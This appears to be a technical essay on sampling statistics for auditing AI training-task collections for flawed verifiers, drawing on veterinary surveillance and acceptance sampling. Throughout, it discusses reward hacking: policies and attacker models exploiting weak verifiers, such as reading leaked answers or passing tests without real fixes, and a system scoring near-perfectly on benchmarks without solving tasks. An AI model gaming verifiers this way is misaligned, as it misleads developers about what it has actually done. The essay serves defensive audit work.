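According to a table for veterinary surveys on GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website, detecting a disease that affects 1 percent of animals requires testing 96 animals in a population of 100, 258 in 1,000, 290 in 5,000, 294 in 10,000 and 299 in an infinite population. The sample size barely grows past a few thousand animals because each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking a sick animal, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. In smaller populations, a smaller sample is enough because it uses up a large share of the healthy animals.

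The required sample grows with the collection if auditors want to detect a fixed number of flawed tasks rather than a fixed share. Ten flawed tasks are 1 percent of a collection of 1,000 but 0.1 percent of a collection of 10,000, so each random draw is less likely to find one in the larger collection. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health agency, gives an example with a test that detects 86 percent of infected animals. To find at least one of ten infected animals, a vet needs to test 59 animals from a herd of 200 or 300 from a herd of 1,000, about 30 percent of the herd in both cases. If only one task is flawed, auditors need to sample 95 percent of a collection of any size, which is 69,255 of the 72,900 tasks in INTELLECT-3.

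Inspecting a fixed percentage of every collection therefore makes little sense. Aslam and colleagues make the same point about laws that prescribe audits of 1 percent of precincts. Suppose a developer always inspects 3 percent of the tasks. A collection of 10,000 tasks gets a sample of 300, which is about right for a design rate of 1 percent. A collection of 1,000 gets a sample of 30, which has a power of only 26 percent at the same rate. A collection of 72,900 gets a sample of 2,187, more than seven times what the design rate requires.

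Vets can usually choose a design rate well above a single case. Martin and colleagues explain that it is rare for only one animal in a herd to be ill, because infectious diseases spread and even other diseases tend to cluster. They mention that bovine tuberculosis might affect 5 to 10 percent of the cattle in an infected herd, so a survey doesn't need to detect one case in ten thousand. Flaws in tasks don't spread by infection, though copying code can have a similar effect. A flaw that an engineer introduced by hand in one task may well be the only one of its kind. A sample can't rule out such flaws at a reasonable cost, so the developer has to decide whether they matter.

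### Choosing the design rate from the harm it would do

Aslam and colleagues set the number of bad items an audit should be able to detect at the smallest number that could change the outcome. Their example is an election with 400 precincts and a reported margin of 1 percent of the vote. They assume that a cheat would not dare to change more than 20 percent of the votes in any precinct. Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so each corrupted precinct can shift the margin by at most 40 percent of its votes. Reversing the result would therefore require corrupting at least 10 precincts, and officials must check 103 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them.

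For a training run, the equivalent of a reversed election is an exploit that takes hold. With p again as the chance of a rewarded exploit per episode on a flawed task, a run of E episodes contains E × f × p of them on average. A developer who can tolerate T rewarded exploits can therefore tolerate a flaw rate of:

f = T / (E × p)

The run in the invented example has 4,096,000 episodes. With p at 1 in 1,000, the expected number of rewarded exploits is 4,096 × f. A developer who tolerates 300 rewarded exploits can accept a flaw rate of 300/4,096, or 7.3 percent, which is 732 of the 10,000 tasks. Detecting that rate takes a sample of 40 tasks, or about 22 hours of work. A developer who tolerates one rewarded exploit can accept 2.4 flawed tasks, or two after rounding down. Detecting two flawed tasks takes 7,764 inspections, or about 4,270 hours.

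The value of p matters just as much as the tolerance, as the following table shows.

| Chance of a rewarded exploit per episode on a flawed task | Flawed tasks allowed if 300 exploits are tolerable | Tasks to inspect | Flawed tasks allowed if one exploit is tolerable | Tasks to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 401 | less than one | at least 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 732 | 40 | 2 | 7,764 |
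| 1 in 10,000 | 7,324 | 3 | 24 | 1,173 |

The assumptions about training affect the sample size far more than any choice of statistical method. At a flaw rate of 1 percent, using the exact formula instead of the simple one reduces the sample of 299 tasks by 5. Changing the assumptions about training moves the sample size from 3 tasks to nearly the whole collection, so two auditors who agree on all the statistics can still arrive at sample sizes that differ by a factor of a thousand.

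The evidence for any particular tolerance is weak. A tolerance of 300 leaves little margin because it is near the lower end of the few hundred rewards that preceded a take-off in Lyu and colleagues' runs. It could be too cautious for scattered, unrelated flaws. But a policy that has already learned to cheat may have a far higher p than the developer assumes. A tolerance of one seems right only where a single exploit does damage by itself, such as by reaching a real computer system outside the sandbox.

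It makes sense to treat the calculated rate as an upper limit and to set a lower one if the budget allows. In the bottom row of the table, the formula would let a developer train on a collection in which 73 percent of tasks have a flaw, after inspecting only three tasks, because the policy is unlikely to find the exploits. But p may not stay that low over a long run, since training changes what the policy does. With p at 1 in 1,000, a flaw rate of 1 percent corresponds to 41 rewarded exploits, about a seventh of the number at which problems might begin.

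A team can also start from its budget. With 100 hours, it can inspect about 180 tasks. Swapping n and D in Cannon and Roe's formula gives the number of flawed tasks that such a sample would detect with 95 percent power: [1 − 0.05^(1/180)] × [10,000 − 89.5], or about 164, a flaw rate of 1.6 percent. The team can then decide whether 164 flawed tasks would be acceptable. If p is 1 in 1,000, those tasks would yield about 67 rewarded exploits.

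The developer should write down the design rate before inspections begin, however it was chosen, because otherwise it is easy to raise the rate to get around an unwelcome sample size. Animal-health authorities write their rates into emergency plans. *Assessing the value of PCR assays in oral fluid samples*, a study of tests for three swine diseases, takes its regional threshold from US response plans, which call for a 95 percent chance of detection when 2 percent of premises are infected.

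### The price of more confidence

A power of 95 percent is a convention. At that power, the audit would miss a collection flawed at the design rate one time in 20. The developer can reduce this risk by inspecting more tasks. The general formula replaces 0.05 with the tolerated risk of a miss.

| Power | Risk of a miss at the design rate | Sample for 1 percent (simple formula) | Sample for a single flaw among 10,000 |
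|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 in 10 | 230 | 9,000 |
| 95 percent | 1 in 20 | 299 | 9,500 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 100 | 459 | 9,900 |
| 99.9 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 688 | 9,990 |

Each tenfold reduction in the risk requires the same number of further inspections, about 229 at a design rate of 1 percent, which take 126 hours. Halving the design rate from 1 to 0.5 percent requires 299 more inspections. A developer with spare hours must choose between reducing the risk and lowering the design rate, and the uncertainty about training is usually a reason to choose the lower design rate.

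Repeated audits are the main reason to choose power above 95 percent. APHIS gives the example of an inspector who samples 100 shipments a month. At 95 percent, up to five infected shipments a month could go undetected, and at 99 percent only one. The same applies to a developer who adds a new batch of tasks every week and audits each batch separately. If 20 batches in a year have flaws at the design rate, audits with 95 percent power will pass one of them on average.

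### Passing or failing a whole collection

An audit done to decide whether to use a collection is a form of acceptance sampling, which factories developed to inspect deliveries of parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig set out to stop defective batches with as little inspection as possible. Their later tables, in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), were used to inspect products for the Bell telephone system. A sampling plan consists of a sample size and an allowable number of defects, and a batch fails if inspectors find more.

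Under the plans discussed so far, a collection passes only if the auditors find no flaws in the sample. To judge such a plan, statisticians plot the probability of passing against the true share of flawed items, a graph they call the operating characteristic. For a sample of 299 tasks, the curve starts at 100 percent for a collection without flaws and drops steeply. The probability of passing is 74 percent at a flaw rate of 0.1 percent, 50 percent at about 0.23 percent, 22 percent at 0.5 percent, and 5 percent at the design rate of 1 percent. The curve then flattens towards zero, with a 0.2 percent probability of passing at a flaw rate of 2 percent.

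The probability of failing the audit rises gradually with the flaw rate, with no sudden jump at the design rate. A collection with half the design rate will usually fail, and one with a tenth of it will fail about a quarter of the time. Dodge and Romig define the producer's risk as the probability of failing a batch of normal quality, and the consumer's risk as the probability of passing a batch at the highest tolerable defect rate. They set the consumer's risk at 10 percent because they had found that value most useful in practice.

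Taking a larger sample and allowing one or two flaws in it reduces the producer's risk. Each plan in the next table has a 5 percent chance of passing a collection whose flaw rate equals the design rate.

| True flaw rate | 299 tasks, no flaws allowed | 473 tasks, one allowed | 628 tasks, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | passes 74 percent of the time | 92 percent | 97 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 22 percent | 32 percent | 39 percent |
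| 1 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.08 percent | 0.03 percent |

Whether the extra inspections are worthwhile depends on what happens after a failure. Dodge and Romig assume that inspectors then examine every remaining item, so each unnecessary failure adds many inspections. In their example, a batch of 1,000 pieces should rarely pass if 3 percent are defective, and normal production has 0.45 percent defective. With a sample of 75 and no defects allowed, 28.7 percent of normal batches fail, and inspectors examine an average of 340 pieces per batch, including the full checks after failures. With a sample of 170 and two defects allowed, only 4.2 percent fail, and the average falls to 205, the lowest of all the plans they compare.

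The same happens in the invented example if failing the audit means inspecting all 10,000 tasks. When the true flaw rate is 0.1 percent, the plan that allows no flaws requires about 2,800 inspections on average, and the plan that allows two requires about 870.

But few developers would inspect every task by hand after finding one flaw. They would more likely repair it, search for the same defect elsewhere and perhaps inspect some more tasks. If a failed audit leads only to that, it adds little work, and the plan that allows no flaws is better because it gives the same protection with fewer than half the inspections. Using all 628 inspections on a plan that allows no flaws would lower the design rate to 0.48 percent. A confirmed flaw in a verifier also deserves a response whatever the plan allows, since the same faulty code may serve hundreds of tasks. Dodge and Romig say that sampling may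 be unsuitable for vital characteristics where inspecting every item is feasible.

Auditors can also save work by inspecting in stages. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 items. The first inspects 134 items and passes the batch if at most three are defective. The second inspects 88, passes the batch if at most one is defective, and fails it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, it inspects another 88 and passes the batch if the total is at most four. Both plans have about an 8 percent chance of passing a batch that is 5 percent defective, but when the batch is 1 percent defective, the second inspects only about 106 items on average rather than 134. If an audit allows no flaws, the auditors can simply stop at the first confirmed flaw. At a flaw rate of 1 percent, they would stop after 95 tasks on average instead of inspecting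 all 299.

An audit needs a much larger sample to tell an acceptable collection from a slightly worse one than from a much worse one. In another example from the chapter, a plan for a batch of 500 should accept the batch about 95 percent of the time if the defect rate is 5 percent and about 20 percent of the time if it is 15 percent. This plan requires 51 inspections. If the higher rate is 8 percent instead of 15, it requires 226, nearly half the batch.

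### Estimating the flaw rate takes a larger sample

Dodge and Romig note that their method uses the number of defects in a sample only to decide what to do next, not to estimate the quality of the batch. Developers often want that estimate too, for example to compare two suppliers of tasks or to see whether a new review process works. A sample planned for detection is usually too small for this. If the true flaw rate is 1 percent, about nine in ten samples of 299 will contain between one and six flawed tasks, giving estimates from 0.3 to 2 percent.

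To plan an estimate, the auditors need a guess at the flaw rate f and a margin of error d. Otte, in guidance for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, gives the standard formula, in which z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

n = z² × f × (1 − f) / d²

The formula comes from the standard error of a proportion, √(f(1 − f)/n), which measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. About 95 percent of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true flaw rate, so the auditors set d equal to 1.96 standard errors and solve for n.

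Suppose the auditors expect a flaw rate of about 1 percent and want to estimate it to within half a percentage point. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or 1,522 tasks. That is more than a tenth of the collection, the point at which Martin and colleagues recommend a correction for finite populations. The corrected size is 1/(1/1,522 + 1/10,000), or 1,321 tasks. Inspecting them would take about 727 hours, four and a half times as long as inspecting the 294 tasks needed to detect the same flaw rate. Halving the margin to a quarter of a percentage point raises the corrected size to 3,784 tasks.

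A margin of error can be absolute or relative, and Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns that software and published formulas often don't make clear which they use. In Stevenson's example, 15 percent of cattle are expected to be infected and the margin is 20 percent of that share, or three percentage points, which requires a sample of 545 cattle. Rarer flaws require larger samples for the same relative margin. At a flaw rate of 1 percent, that margin is only 0.2 percentage points, and reaching it would take about 4,870 of the 10,000 tasks.

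The sample size also depends on the flaw rate assumed in the formula. Otte recommends assuming 50 percent if there is no information, because the variation between samples is then greatest and the sample is certain to be large enough. For rare flaws, this makes the sample much larger than necessary. With a margin of half a percentage point, auditors would inspect 7,935 tasks instead of the 1,321 needed if they assumed 1 percent. Too low a guess makes the sample too small. If the auditors assume 1 percent and the true rate is 3 percent, their 1,321 tasks will give a margin of about 0.9 points instead of 0.5. Flaw rates varied so widely between Rajan's audits that a rate from someone else's collection is a poor guide. A developer with no earlier audit of the same collection can first inspect the 294 tasks needed for detection, without stopping at the first flaw, and use the number of flaws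 found to decide how many more tasks an estimate would need.

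## Allowing for flaws the inspection misses

The sample sizes above make no allowance for flaws that inspectors miss, whether the inspector is an engineer or a language model that writes cheating solutions. The sensitivity of an inspection, written s below, is the probability that inspecting a flawed task reveals its flaw. A randomly drawn task then leads to a finding with probability f × s instead of f, and the power of the audit becomes:

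power = 1 − (1 − f × s)^n

With a flaw rate f of 1 percent and a sensitivity s of 50 percent, f × s is 0.005, and 95 percent power requires 598 tasks, compared with 299 if the inspection caught every flaw. The required sample size is roughly 3/(f × s), so halving the sensitivity doubles it.

Vets have dealt with this problem for decades, because tests for animal diseases miss some sick animals. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, complained that most surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions were "virtually always invalid". They derived an exact formula without either assumption. APHIS uses a simpler one by Cannon (2001), which adds sensitivity to the one-line formula for finite collections:

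n = [1 − 0.05^(1/D)] × [N − (s × D − 1)/2] / s

For the 100 flawed tasks in the invented example and a sensitivity of 50 percent, this gives 0.02951 × 9,975.5 / 0.5, or 589 tasks. Inspecting them at 33 minutes each would take about 324 hours.

| Sensitivity | Sample for 95 percent power (simple formula) | Sample from a collection of 10,000 | Power of a sample of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 299 | 294 | 95 percent |
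| 80 percent | 373 | 368 | 91 percent |
| 50 percent | 598 | 589 | 78 percent |
| 30 percent | 998 | 983 | 59 percent |
| 10 percent | 2,995 | 2,950 | 26 percent |

Imperfect sensitivity also limits a full inspection. If auditors inspect every task at sensitivity s, their probability of finding at least one of D flawed tasks is 1 − (1 − s)^D. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives this formula for testing a whole population. With one flawed task and a sensitivity of 50 percent, the probability is only 50 percent, and a larger budget for new tasks cannot raise it because none remain to inspect. At that sensitivity, the collection must contain at least five flawed tasks for a full inspection to reach 95 percent power.

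APHIS says sensitivity has to cover the whole testing process, from taking the specimen to interpreting the result. In a task audit, someone has to think of an exploit, get it to pass the verifier, and recognise that the passing attempt is an exploit. If a model finds a working exploit for 60 percent of flawed tasks and a reviewer confirms 80 percent of those, the overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent.

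An inspection can detect a flaw at one step and still pass the flawed item because a later step ignores the finding. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125. None of those notes made a conversation fail, because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed conditions.

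### How much the result depends on the attacker

Rajan's audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks shows how much sensitivity can vary between two language models doing the same job. The attacking model received the bug report, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it was not to reproduce. It proposed up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those in which the model had enough confidence. A task counted as hackable if it accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix.

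| Attacker | Hackable tasks found among 49 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one run | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29 and 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, found in any of the three runs | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs without the reference fix | 14, 18 and 15 |

The tests were the same throughout, but the older model found 22 percent of the tasks hackable and the newer one found an average of 58 percent. Rajan concludes that such a rate reflects both the tests and the attacker, and recommends naming the attacker and repeating the run. If all 35 tasks have a flaw, the older model found at most 31 percent of the flawed tasks, and no run of the newer model found more than 83 percent. The true shares may be lower, because both models may have missed flaws in other tasks. But some of the 35 may be sound, since two correct programs can behave differently and no person read the newer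 model's patches.

The close agreement between the three runs is weak evidence that they missed few flaws. Of the 35 tasks, 21 came up in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one. If every hackable task had the same chance of coming up in each run, that chance would be about 80 percent, and the three runs together would miss fewer than 1 in 100. But all three runs used the same model and prompt. A flaw that this model does not recognize as exploitable would be absent from every run and would not affect their agreement. In a later audit of scientific tasks, for example, single attempts by a language model exposed none of five faulty verifiers, which Rajan then found by feeding them corrupted versions of the reference output.

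Attackers also find more flaws when they can read the verifier's source code. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had three models attack 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a computer's command line. In three attempts per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 69 percent and Claude Opus 5 hacked 87 percent. When the models could read the code, the figures rose to 95, 98 and 100 percent. An audit should therefore give its attackers the verifier, even though the policy won't have it during training, because a policy with millions of episodes can stumble on flaws that an attacker with three attempts would miss.

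### More tasks or more attempts per task

Auditors with a fixed budget can inspect many tasks briefly or fewer tasks thoroughly. If each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw with probability 0.3, independently of other attempts at the same task, then k attempts have a combined sensitivity of 1 − 0.7^k. Making three attempts per task raises the sensitivity to 0.657, which reduces the required sample from 998 tasks to 455 but increases the total number of attempts from 998 to 1,365.

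Making one attempt per task requires the fewest attempts in total, but not necessarily the least work, because auditors must also prepare each task by reading it, building its working environment and checking that the reference solution passes. The table shows the total work of the audit, measured in attempts, for three levels of preparation work.

| Attempts per task | Sensitivity | Tasks needed | Total cost if preparation is free | If preparation costs one attempt | If preparation costs five attempts |
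|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 percent | 998 | 998 | 1,996 | 5,988 |
| 2 | 51.0 percent | 586 | 1,172 | 1,758 | 4,102 |
| 3 | 65.7 percent | 455 | 1,365 | 1,820 | 3,640 |
| 4 | 76.0 percent | 393 | 1,572 | 1,965 | 3,537 |
| 5 | 83.2 percent | 359 | 1,795 | 2,154 | 3,590 |

If preparing a task takes as much work as c attempts, the total work is 998 × (c + 1) with one attempt per task and 455 × (c + 3) with three. Three attempts take less work than one when c is above about 0.68, but between there and about 1.5, two attempts take the least. Preparation could easily take more work than several attempts by a language model for a software task whose environment takes an engineer some time to get running, while a logic puzzle may need almost no preparation.

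These figures assume that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is almost certainly wrong. The results of Zeng and colleagues allow a rough test of this assumption. Claude Opus 5 hacked all 102 tasks when it could read the verifier, so every task apparently had a flaw. If those flaws were equally easy to find, the success rate of a single attempt would predict how many tasks are hacked within three attempts.

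| Attacker without the verifier's source code | Success rate per attempt | Tasks hacked in three attempts if all were equally hard | Tasks actually hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 percent | 55 percent | 37 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 percent | 82 percent | 69 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 percent | 97 percent | 87 percent |

All three models fell well short of the prediction because their repeated successes came disproportionately from the same easy tasks. Extra attempts therefore help less than they would if attempts were independent. At Gemini's actual rates, three attempts per task become more efficient than one only when preparing a task takes as many resources as about 2.3 attempts. If attempts were independent, that threshold would be about 0.5.

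In the extreme case, the attacker always finds 30 of the 100 flaws in the invented example and never finds the other 70. One attempt per task still has an average sensitivity of 0.3, so 998 tasks are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flaw. Second and third attempts on the same task triple the work and find nothing more. The other 70 flaws would stay hidden even if the auditors inspected all 10,000 tasks. A larger sample can make up for an inspection that sometimes misses a flaw, but not for one that can't find it, so a clean audit is evidence only about the flaws that the inspection can find.

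A different method of inspection may find some of those hidden flaws. Suppose two methods each find 30 percent of flaws. Together they find 30 percent if they catch exactly the same flaws, 51 percent if their successes are independent, and 60 percent if they catch entirely different flaws. Having an engineer read the verifier or feeding it corrupted reference outputs is therefore probably a better use of time than a fourth run of the same model with the same prompt.

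### False alarms

An inspection can also report a flaw in a sound task. In the first version of the SWE-bench Verified audit, Rajan counted 14 of 49 tasks as hackable, or 28.6 percent. On three of them, however, every patch that passed was the reference fix with at most trivial changes in wording. Removing these three from the count reduced the rate to 11 of 49, or 22.4 percent.

The problem is worse when the attacker is not shown the reference fix and so can't avoid it. Without the reference fix, Rajan's stronger model returned the correct fix in 28 of 91 passing "exploits" (the 31 percent mentioned earlier), compared with 6 of 141 with it. The model labelled one of its patches a "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small repair, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, which are public. Rajan's check first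 compares the text of each passing patch with the reference fix, which takes almost no compute, and then runs both on 6 to 12 inputs to see whether they behave differently.

Without such a check, false alarms quickly ruin an audit that allows no flaws. If the inspection wrongly flags 1 percent of sound tasks, a sample of 299 from a perfectly sound collection will produce at least one flag 95 percent of the time. Vets sometimes allow a set number of positive tests, called the cut-point, but they must then test many more animals. Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* gives figures for a herd of 1,000 with 10 percent infected and a test that detects 95 percent of infected animals. If the test never gives false alarms, a sample of 30 is enough. If it gives false alarms for 5 percent of healthy animals, the vet must test 108 and allow up to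 nine positive results. With flaws in 1 percent of tasks and false alarms in 1 percent of sound ones, auditors would need to sample roughly 1,600 tasks and allow about 22 flags, even if they never missed a flaw.

Confirming each flag takes far less work, since a sample of 299 with those rates would produce only about six. But APHIS warns that a protocol strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms will also miss more real cases. In Rajan's results, counting a patch only when it differs from the reference fix on an input mentioned in the bug report reduces the older model's hackable tasks from 11 to 4, and the newer model's from 28, 29 and 28 to 12, 11 and 9. Some of the discarded patches are harmless alternatives, but others are real exploits, including one that worked only for a property with the name used in the test.

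An audit may be unable to confirm or refute some of the defects it reports. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, used a language model to look for defects in the official verifiers of six benchmarks, then tested its reports by running code. In one group of 70 reports, the tests confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Another 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not earn full marks in the researchers' setup, and one test failed to run. Treating all the inconclusive reports as false alarms would lower the audit's sensitivity without anyone noticing, so auditors should count them separately and, where possible, repair the setup and rerun the tests.

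### Correcting an estimated flaw rate

Missed flaws and false alarms also distort estimates of how common flaws are. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. Let g be the share of inspected tasks that the inspection reports as flawed, and a the share of sound tasks that it reports by mistake. The reports come from flawed tasks that it catches and sound tasks that it wrongly flags, so:

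g = s × f + a × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

f = (g − a) / (s − a)

Suppose an inspection with 60 percent sensitivity and a 2 percent false-alarm rate flags 26 of 1,000 tasks. The uncorrected estimate of the flaw rate is 2.6 percent. The corrected estimate is (0.026 − 0.02) / (0.6 − 0.02), or 1.0 percent. About 20 of the 26 flags would be false alarms.

At such low rates, the result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. The next table repeats the calculation with slightly different assumptions for two collections, one with few flags and one with many.

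| Flags among 1,000 tasks | Estimate if false-alarm rate is 1 percent | If 2 percent | If 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2.7 percent | 1.0 percent | −0.7 percent |
| 194 | 31.2 percent | 30.0 percent | 28.8 percent |

An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate hardly matters when 30 percent of tasks have a flaw, but when only 1 percent do, it can nearly triple the estimated flaw rate or make it negative. Random sampling adds further uncertainty. Even if the auditors know s and a exactly, the standard error of the 1.0 percent estimate is √(g × (1 − g)/n) / (s − a), or 0.87 percentage points. If they estimated the false-alarm rate from only 200 sound tasks, the standard error rises to about 1.9 points.

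Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women, 12 of whom tested positive. The correction lowers the estimated rate from 5.3 percent to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV in an earlier study. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false-alarm rate for one catalogue was based on only three labelled examples, and three of four corrected rates came out negative.

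Researchers sometimes replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. That avoids an impossible number, but readers could mistake the zero for evidence that the collection is sound, so it is better to report the interval. The correction also becomes unstable when s is close to a, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The inspection then flags sound tasks almost as often as flawed ones, and the formula divides by nearly zero.

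If auditors confirm every flag, a is close to zero and the correction reduces to f = g/s. Two confirmed flaws in a sample of 294, with a sensitivity of 50 percent, give an estimate of 1.4 percent instead of 0.7. This version is much more stable, but it always gives an estimate of zero for a clean sample, whatever the sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the check that passed all 100 conversations. After a clean sample, auditors have to use the power formula again to see how high the flaw rate could be without their noticing.

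### Measuring sensitivity with planted flaws

All these calculations need a value for s, and ordinary inspections don't supply one, because nobody knows how many flaws they missed. One way to estimate it is to re-examine some of the items that the inspection passed. Thaman (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* for software that detects cheating in agents' attempts. Three of 50 flagged attempts were false alarms, and a manual check of 50 unflagged attempts found no cheating. However, a clean sample of 50 is compatible with cheating in up to 5.8 percent of unflagged attempts. If the software had flagged 10 percent of all attempts, its sensitivity could still be as low as 64 percent.

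This approach usually fails when flaws are rare. If an inspection finds 50 of the 100 flawed tasks in the invented example, the other 50 remain among the 9,950 unflagged tasks. A second look at 50 of those tasks would include a missed flaw only about a fifth of the time.

Auditors can instead plant flaws. Someone outside the inspection team takes tasks that appear to be sound and weakens their verifiers, for example by deleting one test or leaving the expected answer in a file that the policy can read. A working exploit for each task proves that the flaw is real. The planter then mixes these tasks into the audit sample without telling the inspectors which they are. The share that the inspectors find and confirm estimates s for the whole process, including flags that a reviewer wrongly dismisses. Auditors can measure the false-alarm rate in the same way, using unaltered tasks known to be sound.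 They must restore the original verifiers before training starts and exclude planted flaws from the audit's findings.

*Veritas* includes a small version of this test, with one correct verifier and one containing a planted defect. This can catch an auditor that flags everything or nothing, but finding the single planted flaw rules out only sensitivities below about 5 percent. If inspectors find 20 of 40 planted flaws, the estimated sensitivity is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 35 to 65 percent. For a design rate of 1 percent, the low end of that interval requires a sample of 855 tasks and the high end 460, so a cautious auditor would plan for 855. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 385 planted flaws, more than most audits could justify.

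The larger worry is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The person who plants them tends to think of the same tricks as the inspectors. A planted flaw is usually a single, clean defect, whereas a natural one may depend on how several files interact, or on a requirement the test writer never considered. Planting can also leave traces, such as a recent edit or an odd gap in a test suite. Edwards and colleagues note that such figures can be used only if the sensitivity measured in one group carries over to the group under study. No statistical formula can guarantee that sensitivity to planted flaws carries over to natural ones.

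Auditors can make planted flaws more realistic by restoring old ones that the team has repaired. Flaws found by an earlier inspection are a biased choice, because they are the kind an inspection can find. Exploits that a policy found during training, after inspectors had passed the task, make a harder and fairer test. Even these exclude flaws nobody has noticed, so it seems sensible to treat the measured sensitivity as an upper limit and repeat the calculation with lower values. If inspectors find 60 percent of planted flaws, the formula gives a sample of 498 tasks for 95 percent power at a design rate of 1 percent. If they find natural flaws only half as often, the same sample has 78 percent power, and reaching 95 percent would take 998 tasks.

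## Drawing the sample when tasks share code or sources

Developers usually write programs to generate large numbers of tasks, and they reuse the same test runner or judging prompt for all of them, so a single mistake can put the same flaw into hundreds of tasks. This clustering of flaws doesn't affect the power of a simple random sample, but it can greatly reduce an audit's power if the auditors also sample in groups, for example by inspecting 30 tasks from each of ten sources.

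### How tasks come to share flaws

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made 50,137 software-repair tasks from only 128 code repositories, including 2,277 tasks from a single one. They inserted bugs into working programs by five methods, which each produced between 2,344 and 17,887 tasks. All tasks from a repository run in the same environment, which saves storage. The environments take up 295 gigabytes, whereas a separate one for each task would need an estimated 50 to 150 terabytes. Repositories that use the same testing framework can also share a parser, the small program that determines from the test output which tests passed, so a mistake in one parser could affect every task in several repositories.

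Some collections spread their tasks over far more repositories. *SWE-Dev* (2025) describes 38,000 tasks from 4,413 repositories, over 4,000 of which contribute fewer than five tasks each. But one automated system generated test cases for the whole collection.

Templates spread flaws on a smaller scale. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) audited 48 tasks in which an AI agent operates simulated everyday apps. The tasks were three variants of each of 16 templates. Abrich repeated the last action of correct runs so that, for instance, the agent sent a colleague the same payment request twice. The verifier accepted a harmful repeat in six tasks, which were all three variants of two templates.

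A flaw can also affect a whole benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for flaws in a benchmark and construct a working exploit. In ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total, BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task, whereas exploits could have worked on at most 2.5 percent of the tasks if each flaw had affected only one. The high scores came from flaws in the design of whole benchmarks, such as scoring programs that relied on output the agent being tested could alter.

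Shared flaws turn up in training collections too. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that, while training a model in 147 environments, they merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories and had to repair the software library and sandbox that the environments shared. In 60 environments, the policy could see some form of the reference answer, usually in feedback or error messages.

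### Why grouping does not weaken a random sample

The power of a simple random sample depends only on the number of flawed tasks, the size of the collection and the size of the sample. The sample does not need to be larger when the flaws are concentrated in a few sources, because the number of possible samples of 300 that contain none of 100 flawed tasks is the same whether those tasks come from one source or fifty.

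Suppose the 10,000 tasks in the invented example come from 50 sources of 200 tasks each, and all 100 flawed tasks are in one source. A random sample of 300 tasks still has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the auditors instead choose 10 sources at random and inspect 30 tasks in each, they also inspect 300 tasks, but their chance of finding a flaw is at most 20 percent. They can find one only if the flawed source is among the 10 they choose.

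| Sources that contain the 100 flawed tasks | Power of 300 tasks drawn at random | Power of 30 tasks in each of 10 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 source with 100 | 95 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 sources with 50 each | 95 percent | 36 percent |
| 5 sources with 20 each | 95 percent | 68 percent |
| 10 sources with 10 each | 95 percent | 85 percent |
| 50 sources with 2 each | 95 percent | 96 percent |

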